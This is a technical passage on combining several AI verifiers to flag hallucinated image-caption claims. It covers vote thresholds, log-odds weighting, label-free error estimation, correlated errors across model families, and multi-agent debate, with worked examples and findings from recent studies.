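The vote threshold, k, is the number of verifiers that must flag a claim before the check flags it. Suppose n verifiers each have a detection rate d and make independent errors. The probability that a particular set of i verifiers flags a hallucinated claim and the other n − i pass it is dⁱ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding up every outcome with at least k flags gives the detection rate of the whole check:

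D = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) dⁱ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Replacing d with each verifier's false alarm rate, f, gives the check's false alarm rate, F. If a share π of claims is hallucinated, precision is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Take five verifiers, each with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. With a threshold of 3, the detection rate is the sum of the probabilities of three, four and five flags, which is 20.5% + 41.0% + 32.8%, or 94.2% before rounding. For correct claims, the same three outcomes add up to 0.86%. The table gives every threshold, with precision for two rates of hallucination:

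| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision, 10% hallucinated | Precision, 1% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 80% | 10% | 47% | 7% |
| At least 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 21% | 2% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 58% | 11% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.86% | 92% | 53% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 99% | 94% |
| All 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

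A threshold of 2 or 3 votes catches more hallucinations than a single verifier and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches about five more hallucinations per hundred but multiplies the false alarms by more than nine. That may be worthwhile if a person reads every flag anyway, but probably isn't if the system deletes flagged text automatically.

### When hallucinations are rare

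The last column shows that a majority vote reduces the loss of precision when hallucinations are rare, but doesn't remove it. Suppose we check 10,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinated. A threshold of 3 flags 94 of the hallucinated claims and 85 correct ones, so nearly half the flags are wrong, although the false alarm rate is under 1%. A threshold of 4 flags 74 hallucinated claims and about five correct ones.

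Recent models may already be in this range for some claims. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares nine models released between 2017 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. It reports that the five most recent produced very few hallucinations, while the four older captioning systems produced many more, especially for film frames showing complex social behaviour.

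The result covers a narrow kind of description. Half of the 200 images were film frames and half came from a standard image collection. The five recent models were instructed to write one sentence and leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene, which removed many chances to hallucinate. For these models, the hallucination count covered only objects absent from the image. When a Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, this counted as a recognition error, although Bai and colleagues' scheme would class it as an object hallucination. Wrong colours, positions and counts had no separate category.

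Murlidaran and Eckstein also don't report a rate that could be used in the precision formula. They say that the earlier of the two Gemini models had no hallucinations in the dataset, but a model that hallucinated in 1.5% of descriptions would still have about a 5% chance of producing 200 without any hallucinations. The study therefore supports planning on the assumption that recent models rarely hallucinate objects in short descriptions. It gives little guidance on long captions, where hallucinations are more likely, or on hallucinated attributes and relations.

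It seems best to estimate the hallucination rate separately for each type of claim and choose each threshold to match. If 1% of object claims and 10% of relation claims were hallucinated, five verifiers with the rates above would need a threshold of 4 for objects to reach the precision that a threshold of 3 gives for relations. In practice, the verifiers' own rates would also differ between the two types.

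### Giving better verifiers more weight

Counting flags treats all verifiers alike. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that the best way to combine independent voters of known accuracy is to give each a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the voter is right. The weight is 0 for a voter who guesses, 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time and 2.94 for one who is right 95% of the time. The side with the larger total wins.

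Suppose verifier A is right 95% of the time and verifiers B, C, D and E are each right 70% of the time. A and B flag "the coat is blue", and the other three pass it. A simple majority passes the claim by three votes to two. The weighted vote flags it, because A and B have a combined weight of 3.79 and the other three have 2.54. All four weaker verifiers would have to oppose A to outvote it.

In this group, a simple majority is right 90.3% of the time, which is worse than A alone. The weighted vote is right 95.4% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points better than A alone. Most of its gain over the simple majority comes from preventing the weaker verifiers from overruling A.

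Using a single accuracy for each verifier assumes that it is equally reliable on hallucinated and correct claims. Comparing the two totals directly also assumes that both kinds of claim are equally common. In the coat example, the difference of 1.25 implies a 78% probability that the claim is hallucinated. If only 10% of claims are hallucinated, the check has to subtract ln 9, or 2.20, from the total for flagging. The probability then falls to 28%, so the check should pass the claim.

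Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give a formula that avoids both assumptions. In terms of detection and false alarm rates, it is

score = ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ ln(d / f) + Σ ln((1 − d) / (1 − f))

where the first sum covers the verifiers that flagged the claim and the second covers those that passed it. A positive score means that the claim is more likely hallucinated than not.

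Suppose A detects 80% of hallucinations with a false alarm rate of 1%, while each of the others detects 60% with a false alarm rate of 20%. The starting odds of a hallucination are 1 to 9. A's flag multiplies them by 80, B's flag by 3, and each of the three passes by 1/2. The result is 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%, so the weighted vote now reverses the majority even though hallucinations are uncommon. A's flag raises the odds so much because A seldom flags a correct claim. If A had passed the claim instead, its vote would have divided the odds by only about 5.

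When all verifiers have the same rates, this formula reduces to a vote threshold. If each verifier flags 80% of hallucinated claims and 10% of correct ones, each flag multiplies the odds of hallucination by 8 and each pass multiplies them by 2/9. With five verifiers, three flags are enough for a positive score if 10% of claims are hallucinated, but four are needed if 1% are.

A cut-off of zero gives equal weight to a missed hallucination and a needless flag. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the check should flag any claim whose probability of being a hallucination is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At a hallucination rate of 10%, two flags out of five give a probability of 7%, which would be enough to flag the claim.

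The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rates. A verifier that judges 20 test claims without a mistake has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, so its vote would always decide the result. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the estimate 21/22 and the weight 3.04. These weights increase with measured accuracy, unlike those in *SCoOP*, which increase with consistency.

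Weighting has produced fairly small gains in published tests. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six language models judge text for relevance, toxicity and the accuracy of summaries. A weighted vote was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time, compared with 80%, 69% and 60% for a simple majority. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) applied log-odds weights to the votes of 17 VLMs answering questions about images. The weighted vote scored 86.7% on one benchmark, compared with 86.3% for the best single model, and fell slightly below the best model on another. Bugaud attributes this to correlated errors, whereas all the formulas above assume that errors are independent.

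### Estimating error rates without labels

Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the weights in their test from the votes alone, without anyone checking the claims, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method works because how often verifiers agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 82% of claims, and C agrees with each of them on 66%. If hallucinated and correct claims are equally easy to judge and errors are independent, two verifiers with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The three agreement rates then give accuracies of 90% for A and B and 70% for C.

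The full method estimates separate rates for hallucinated and correct claims, and it works by repetition:

1. Give each claim a provisional probability of being hallucinated, such as the share of verifiers that flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as partial labels, and use them to estimate each verifier's detection and false alarm rates and the overall rate of hallucination.
3. Put the estimates into the scoring formula to calculate a new probability for each claim.
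4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A verifier that often disagrees with the others loses weight in the second step, which changes the probabilities in the third, and so on.

The method needs at least three verifiers, because one agreement rate between two of them can't determine two accuracies. It also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given the truth. If A and B agreed on 82% of claims partly because they made the same mistakes, the calculation would overestimate their accuracy.

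The verifiers must also be right more often than wrong, because agreement alone doesn't show which answer is correct. In the example with three verifiers, accuracies of 10%, 10% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a version that chooses between the two interpretations by which one fits the majority votes better. If most verifiers accept a common type of false claim, the method will therefore estimate low accuracy for the few verifiers that flag it.

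Finally, each verifier's error rates must be the same for every claim. This is unrealistic if the data mixes claims about large and small objects, or claims about objects and relations. Running the method separately for each type of claim helps, but it leaves fewer claims for each estimate.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured the effect of small samples using five language models that rated texts. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.555 for Dawid–Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. With samples of 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene lost nearly all of this advantage, at 0.529 against 0.526. The ratings had five levels, so each model's table of true and reported ratings had 25 cells. With 50 summaries, 86% of the cells held fewer than five observations.

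Flagging claims requires estimating only two rates per verifier, so the problem should be less severe. But if 10% of 50 claims are hallucinated, each verifier's detection rate still depends on about five claims, and the method also has to infer which five.

Some labelled claims would make these estimates more reliable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared two ways to use a limited set of labels when combining language-model judges. Using the labels to correct the whole panel's scores usually worked better than using them to keep only the most accurate judges.

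### Voting on the type of error

Verifiers should vote separately on whether a claim is wrong and which type of error it contains. Suppose a caption mentions two umbrellas, but the photograph shows only one rolled-up newspaper. Two of five verifiers pass the claim. The other three flag it, one as invention, one as mischaracterization and one as miscounting. If "correct" competes with the error types in a single vote, it wins with two votes, although three verifiers found the claim false. If the verifiers first vote on whether the claim is wrong, they flag it three to two. The vote on error type is then a three-way tie, and the check can report an error of uncertain type.

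Only the verifiers that flagged the claim can usefully classify its type, so the second vote usually has fewer voters. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply directly, because there are more than two options. With five classes, the correct one can win even if each verifier chooses it only 40% of the time, provided that the other votes are spread evenly. But if 50% of the votes tend to go to one wrong class, adding verifiers makes that class more likely to win.

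Verifiers are most likely to split between invention and mischaracterization, since human annotators also confuse the two. If the verifiers agree that a claim is one or the other but disagree on which, reporting both labels seems better than picking one by a one-vote margin.

Dawid–Skene can handle types of hallucination by estimating how often each verifier mistakes one class for another. With five classes, each verifier's confusion matrix has 25 cells, so a group of five verifiers has 125. Only hallucinated claims help fill these cells, so a set of 1,000 claims with a 10% hallucination rate provides about 100 useful examples.

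### Ties, abstentions and human review

An even number of verifiers can tie, and the probability that the claim is hallucinated then depends on the verifiers' error rates and the overall rate of hallucination, so it isn't necessarily 50%. If all the verifiers are equally accurate, and no better on correct claims than on hallucinated ones, the votes cancel out, leaving the probability at the overall rate of hallucination. With detection rates of 80%, false alarm rates of 10% and a hallucination rate of 10%, two flags out of four give a probability of 26%. The flags count for more than the passes because these verifiers seldom raise false alarms. A check that minimises errors should pass the claim, while one meant to catch as many hallucinations as possible might flag it.

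Leaving abstentions out of the count makes a fixed threshold stricter. If two of the five verifiers abstain and the threshold stays at 3, all three remaining verifiers have to flag the claim, and the detection rate falls from 94.2% to 51.2%. Lowering the threshold to 2 of 3 raises the detection rate to 89.6%, with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. The scoring formula makes this adjustment automatically, because an abstention adds nothing to the score.

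Ignoring abstentions assumes that a verifier abstains equally often on hallucinated and correct claims. If it answers "can't tell" for 20% of hallucinated claims and 5% of correct ones, an abstention is evidence of a hallucination and should multiply the odds of one by 4. A detector that can't judge relations at all abstains on every claim about them, so those abstentions provide no evidence.

Split votes can go to a person. The next table shows what five verifiers with the same rates would be expected to do with 1,000 claims, 100 of them hallucinated:

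| Flags | Hallucinated claims | Correct claims | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 531 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 295 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 66 | 7% |
| 3 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 74% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0.01 | 99.97% |

With a threshold of 3, the check makes about 13 or 14 errors. A person who reviewed the 28 claims with three flags, and judged them all correctly, would remove about seven false alarms. Reviewing the 71 claims with two flags would find about five more hallucinations. Reviewing both groups would take about 99 reviews and leave only one error. The claims with three flags are the better place to start because about one review in four would change the result.

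*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes two scores for ranking uncertain cases. Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes split, so it is 0.67 nats whether two or three of the five verifiers flag a claim. The other score is the entropy of the probability from Dawid–Skene, which accounts for the verifiers' error rates. With the rates in the table, it would be 0.26 nats for two flags and 0.58 for three, correctly ranking claims with three flags first.

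A stronger model can review some of these cases before a person does. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* mentions Trust-or-Escalate, a 2025 method in which cheaper judges send a case to more expensive ones when their confidence is low. In either arrangement, a false claim that every verifier approves never reaches the reviewer. If the verifiers' errors were independent, this would happen to only about 1 in 3,000 hallucinated claims, but it happens far more often when verifiers make the same mistakes.

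## When verifiers make the same mistakes

The results for five independent verifiers change a lot if the verifiers sometimes repeat one another's judgements. Suppose each still has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, but on a random 30% of claims, all five copy one judgement. A copied judgement is only as good as a single verifier's, so with a threshold of 3 the check's rates become

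D = 0.7 × 94.2% + 0.3 × 80% = 90%

F = 0.7 × 0.86% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.6%

When verifiers make the same mistakes, the detection rate falls only slightly, but false alarms increase about fourfold. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, precision drops from 92% to about 74%. If 1% are hallucinated, it drops from 53% to 20%.

A stricter threshold doesn't repair this. The table assumes that 10% of claims are hallucinated:

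| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Precision with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 94% | 8.7% | 54% | 58% |
| 3 of 5 | 90% | 3.6% | 74% | 92% |
| 4 of 5 | 76% | 3.0% | 73% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 47% | 3.0% | 63% | 99.97% |

When all five verifiers copy a mistaken flag, no threshold can remove it. In this example, raising the threshold from three flags to five loses nearly half of the detections but keeps most of the false alarms. A claim with exactly four flags is 99% likely to be hallucinated, while a claim with five is only 63% likely to be, because a split vote shows that the verifiers didn't copy. Real errors overlap less neatly, but a unanimous vote can still be much weaker evidence than it looks.

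All five verifiers also pass the same hallucinated claim about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.03% if their errors were independent. Adding more verifiers that copy in the same way doesn't help much either, because the detection rate can't exceed 94% and the false alarm rate can't fall below 3%, however many there are.

### The effective number of verifiers

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much two verifiers' mistakes overlap. Each verifier in the example misses 20% of hallucinated claims. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4%. With copying, both miss 8.8% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4%). The most they could both miss is 20%, so the correlation is (8.8 − 4)/(20 − 4), or 0.3. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the two verifiers always miss the same claims.

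The effective number of verifiers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent verifiers whose average vote would be as noisy as that of the n correlated ones. For the five copying verifiers, it gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.3. That seems about right, since a majority of three independent verifiers would have a detection rate of 89.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.8%.

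As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ:

| Error correlation | 3 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 9 verifiers | 17 verifiers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three verifiers already provide most of the information that any number could.

Repeated answers from one model can correlate even more strongly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which tested language models on text only, found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item. Ten ratings therefore gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

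Different models do somewhat better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on a task that was also text-only: judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

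Some of these shared errors may come from sentence pairs that people also find ambiguous. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of human annotators agreed. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on this dataset but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another.

A consensus check needs a separate ρ for hallucinated claims and for correct ones. The cautious verifiers in the earlier Condorcet example flag 30% of hallucinations and 2% of correct claims, with independent errors within each group. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, the correlation between two verifiers' errors over all claims is 0.52, although no verifier copies another. The correlation arises because all the verifiers are much worse at judging hallucinated claims than correct ones. Lowering the vote threshold would help in this case, but replacing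 verifiers to reduce copying would not.

### Seventeen VLMs from eight families

Bugaud's *Hidden Clones*, from March 2026, measured error correlation among VLMs. It tested 17 models from eight families, including five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on three sets of questions about images: VQAv2 (general questions), TextVQA (questions that require reading text in the image) and GQA (questions that combine several objects, attributes or relations).

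| Measure | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20,001 | 5,000 | 12,578 |
| Error correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Error correlation between families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective voters, as published | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Questions on which the vote overrules a correct best model | 2.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Models from the same family made more similar errors, but models from different families also shared many errors. The within-family figures probably include some near-duplicates. For example, the two Molmo entries are the same model with different prompts, and three of the Qwen entries are fine-tuned versions of one model size.

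Bugaud calculated the published numbers of effective voters with the participation ratio, not the formula above. The ratio in effect replaces ρ with the average squared correlation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the ratio gives a higher count. Applying the formula to the published correlations gives only about 1.6 to 2.0 effective voters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports both measures for the errors of 32 language models on text. The formula gives 2.0 to 2.2 effective voters and the participation ratio gives 3.5 to 4.4. Studies that use different measures can therefore report quite different numbers for equally correlated models.

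These VLMs answered questions rather than checking claims for hallucinations. A model that answers "blue" when the coat is red might still reject the claim "the coat is blue". VQAv2 and TextVQA also score each answer against ten people's answers, so a question that people disagree on can lower every model's score at once and raise the correlation. The results are good evidence that VLMs from different families share visual errors, but the exact correlations may not apply to verifiers.

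### Voting within families first

Suppose five Qwen models answer that the coat is blue, and one model from each of four other families answers that it is red. A simple vote chooses "blue" by five to four. Bugaud's hierarchical family voting first takes a vote within each family, then a second vote among the families, with both votes weighted by the log-odds of accuracy. If the families have similar weights, "red" wins the second vote by four to one.

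The ordinary weighted vote scored 0% by definition on the VQAv2 questions where it overruled a correct best model. On the same questions, family voting scored 26% and the best model alone scored 79%, so family voting recovered about a third of what the best model had right. In most of the other cases, the wrong answer presumably had support from several families.

The gain was smaller than the losses elsewhere. Questions that both the best model and the ordinary vote had answered correctly made up 48% of the total. On these, family voting lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 90.2% because it gave more influence to small families that were wrong. This 1.5-point loss subtracts 0.72 points from overall accuracy, more than the 0.65 points added by recovering 26 points on 2.5% of questions.

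Bugaud also tested several refinements:

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Ordinary weighted vote | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Family voting | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Family voting with extra weight for strong families | 87.19% | 85.27% | 64.27% |
| Partial correction for family size | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Trained ranking of candidate answers | 87.38% | 86.48% | 66.47% |

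Plain family voting did worse than the ordinary vote on two of the three benchmarks. The loss was largest on TextVQA, where InternVL3 and Phi-4 were right less than half the time and the Qwen2.5 family was especially good at reading. Giving strong families extra weight helped on VQAv2 but not on TextVQA.

The partial correction divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4, then multiplies it by the accuracy of the family's best member. Before the adjustment for accuracy, the five Qwen2.5 models together count as about 2.6 models, rather than five with no correction or one with full correction. This improved all three results by at most 0.31 points. The trained ranking gained more, up to 2.45 points, but it requires labelled questions. On VQAv2, most of its gain came from questions about numbers, and yes/no questions improved by less than 0.1 points. A check that asks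 verifiers to accept or reject claims may therefore gain little from the trained ranking.

Dropping redundant models saved more than reweighting them. Keeping only the best model from each family cut the number from 17 to eight. Accuracy fell by 0.07 points on VQAv2, didn't change on GQA and fell by 0.74 points on TextVQA. For most claims, the second and third members of a family are probably not worth running, but claims about text in an image may be an exception.

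### More accurate models make more similar errors

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this by comparing language models' answers to text-only multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace questions, which usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

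Pairs of more accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. According to the researchers' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average would do so 74% of the time. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 percentage points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8.

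Strong models may make the same mistakes partly because of which questions they get wrong. A weak model may choose almost at random, while a strong one fails mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. In either case, replacing a weak verifier with a better one from another developer can improve accuracy without adding much independence.

The measure doesn't work for yes/no claims, because two wrong judgements of the same claim always match. For those claims, the relevant figure is how often both verifiers are wrong. Saito and colleagues found that every verifier struggled with Gemini 3 Pro's captions, which suggests that the problem extends to images.

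Kim and colleagues also found that language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. It therefore matters how similar the verifiers are to the captioning model, as well as to one another. Suppose a verifier normally detects 80% of hallucinations but repeats the captioning model's judgement on 30% of claims. It passes those claims because the captioning model wrote them, so its detection rate falls to 56% (0.7 × 80%). If five such verifiers repeat the captioning model's judgement on the same claims and otherwise err independently, a majority vote detects only 66%.

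### When a committee loses to its best member

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (October 2025), Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher tested committees of hallucination detectors on text. They collected 800 answers that language models had given to real users, and people labelled 251 of them as hallucinated. Six language models then judged each answer. The researchers scored the judgements by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 63.9, and three majority-vote committees scored 62.7, 61.2 and 58.9.

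Ren and colleagues suggest that the models made correlated errors, but they didn't measure the correlation. A committee can also lose to its best member because the others are weaker. The published rates make it possible to check this for the best committee, which combined Qwen3-32B with Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Result | If errors were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 68% | 66% |
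| False alarm rate | 12% | 20% |
| F1 | 70 | 63 |

If the models' errors had been independent, this committee would easily have beaten Qwen3-32B, so weak members don't explain the result. The models mostly failed to filter out one another's false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real hallucinations that the annotators missed, since the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

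A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member on factual questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), another text-only study, found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

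### Causes of shared errors

Changing the model family removes some causes of shared errors and leaves others in place:

| Likely cause | Example | Does a new family remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Several models learned from captions that call every large dog a wolf | Only if the new family learned from different data |
| Shared vision encoder | The same smudged patch looks like an umbrella to each model | Only if the new family uses a different encoder |
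| Shared expectations | A red banana becomes yellow | Usually not |
| Ambiguous image | A white coat looks orange under a street lamp | No |

Family names are an imperfect guide to the first two causes. Bugaud counts LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral and Pixtral as separate families, although LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral uses a language model from Mistral, the company that makes Pixtral. When Bugaud grouped the 17 models by their errors alone, the groups only partly matched the families, scoring 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Shared components can have a large effect. On Kim and colleagues' text questions, a Llama vision-language model and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

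Shared expectations are harder to avoid. *CSR-Bench* (2026) found that models from several developers often relied on text instead of visual evidence, and did markedly worse when a question contained a false premise or irrelevant text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that VLMs can answer questions about an image confidently, and often correctly, when there is no image.

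A simple control for a consensus check is to repeat some of the questions with a blank image. If four of five verifiers accept "the banana is yellow" without seeing the photograph, their agreement when they do see it is weak evidence that the banana in the photograph is yellow. The control can show which claims the verifiers would accept from expectation alone, but it can't prove that a verifier ignored the real photograph.

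Using a different kind of tool as the verifier may help more than switching to another model family. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses a separate detector partly because a second attempt within the same model may preserve the bias behind the original error. A detector doesn't generate text, so it should be less likely to infer an umbrella from the surrounding words. Like a VLM, though, it can still mistake a rolled-up newspaper for an umbrella. If the image is ambiguous, the only remedies are a better image or a verdict of "can't tell".

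### Selecting verifiers for diversity

Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, describe V3Fusion, a system that selects a team from a pool of VLMs by how much the models differ. It averages two scores. The first is

1 − P₂/P₁

where P₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong and P₂ is the probability that two randomly chosen models are both wrong. For the five copying verifiers on hallucinated claims, this is 1 − 8.8/20, or 0.56. With independent errors, it would be 0.80. The score also depends on accuracy, however. Independent verifiers that missed 40% of claims would score only 0.60, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy one another.

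The second score compares the models' vision encoders by testing whether they represent the same pairs of images as similar. Tekin and colleagues calculate it on questions that at least one model in the team got wrong, which are the cases where a different view would be most useful. The researchers don't test whether similar encoders cause similar errors.

V3Fusion then trains a small network to combine the selected models' probabilities for each answer. If the team's uncertainty is too high, it averages the probabilities of the whole pool. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the best of six VLMs on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

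| Method | A-OKVQA | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse team with a simple vote | +1.07 | +1.36 | −1.79 |
| All six models with a trained combiner | −1.48 | +3.40 | +0.55 |
| Full system | +1.93 | +4.54 | +2.29 |

Selecting a diverse team helped on two datasets and hurt on the third, so most of the reliable gain seems to need the trained combiner as well, which requires labelled examples and access to the models' probabilities. A team selected for diversity can still include models from the same family. The A-OKVQA team had two sizes of LLaVA, and the MMMU-Pro team had two sizes of DeepSeek-VL2.

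Tests on text gave similar results. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of voters fell from 2.2 to 1.9, apparently because the best models failed on the same items. In Li and colleagues' study of 32 judges, replacing one or two of the strongest members of a five- or seven-model panel with weaker, less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They selected and scored these panels on the same items, so gains on new items could be smaller.

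It therefore seems best to choose verifiers by comparing their errors on labelled claims, and to use model family only as a first guess. Even an unusual kind of verifier can be redundant. In a committee test described later, probes that read a model's internal activations added nothing.

With a threshold of 2 out of 3, a third verifier changes the result only when the first two disagree. Suppose the first two both miss 10% of hallucinated claims and disagree on another 20%. Candidate A misses 15% of all hallucinated claims but half of the disputed ones, so adding it leaves the majority missing 20% (10% + 0.5 × 20%). Candidate B misses 25% overall but only a fifth of the disputed ones, so the majority misses 14%. B is the better choice for detection, although A misses fewer hallucinations on its own. Comparing the candidates on disputed correct claims would show which one removes more false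 alarms. Neither candidate can help catch the 10% of hallucinations that the first two verifiers both miss, unless a single flag is enough to mark a claim as hallucinated.

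## Letting verifiers discuss before they decide

A vote can overrule the only verifier that detected a decisive detail. The alternative is to show the verifiers one another's judgements and reasons, then have them check the image again and revise. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, where an agent is one running copy of a model.

### One claim, round by round

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes EAGLE, a protocol in which three different VLMs have to point to their evidence. Suppose the claim is that the woman in the photograph is holding an umbrella, but she is carrying a rolled-up newspaper.

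1. A small language model reads the question without the image and decides what kind of evidence it needs. "Holding" is a relation, so the instructions tell each VLM to draw boxes around both the woman and the object.
2. Each VLM answers alone, giving its reasoning, its boxes and one short statement of what they show. VLM A boxes the newspaper, describes it as a closed umbrella and answers "yes". VLM B boxes the bicycle's handlebar and also answers "yes". VLM C boxes the newspaper, mentions the print and answers "no".
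3. The system compares the answers, the boxes and the statements. Two boxes match if they share more than 40% of the total area they cover, and every box needs a match. If all three VLMs agree on everything, the process stops here.
4. Otherwise, each VLM receives the image again, with its own first output, the other two outputs and the results of the comparison. It then answers a second time.
5. If there is still no full agreement, the system takes the most popular answer that has at least two supporters with matching evidence. If no answer qualifies, the one with the most votes wins.

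In step 4, A may notice the print on the newspaper and B may stop citing the handlebar as evidence, so all three reject the claim. But C may instead accept that there is an umbrella because two other models reported one, and the false claim then passes unanimously.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a successful correction. Qwen3-VL first answered that a backpack was "white" because it had drawn its box around a nearby chair, then changed its answer to "gray" after receiving the other models' boxes. The other two models had answered "gray" from the start, so a plain vote would have given the same result.

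### Correction and conformity

Discussion improves on a majority vote only when it overturns a wrong majority. Suppose three verifiers each detect 80% of hallucinations, with independent errors. On hallucinated claims, exactly two are right 38.4% of the time and exactly one is right 9.6% of the time. If the lone correct verifier persuades the others in half of its cases, the detection rate rises by 4.8 percentage points. But if a lone wrong verifier also persuades the other two in one in eight of its cases, that would cancel the gain.

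The opposite effect is conformity, in which a verifier abandons a correct judgement because the others disagree. When a correct minority gives way to a wrong majority, the decision is the same as a majority vote would have produced, but there is no longer a visible disagreement that could have prompted a person to review the claim.

*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo conformity by tracking each model's uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its response. If a model's uncertainty in the last round exceeds its lowest earlier value by a margin of half the standard deviation of its uncertainty across the rounds, the method restores the answer from that earlier round. With two rounds, this means keeping whichever answer the model was surer of.

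Restoring answers raised the average accuracy of three VLMs by 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points. This is indirect evidence that models give up some correct answers during debate. The same rule would also restore wrong answers that a model gave confidently.

Shared errors may be a bigger problem than conformity. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the models reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in 17, a correct answer appeared but the final step did not select it. The other 18 failed because models conformed or because the debate became repetitive or lost the required format. Discussion is unlikely to correct an error that all the verifiers share from the start.

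### What a unanimous result is worth

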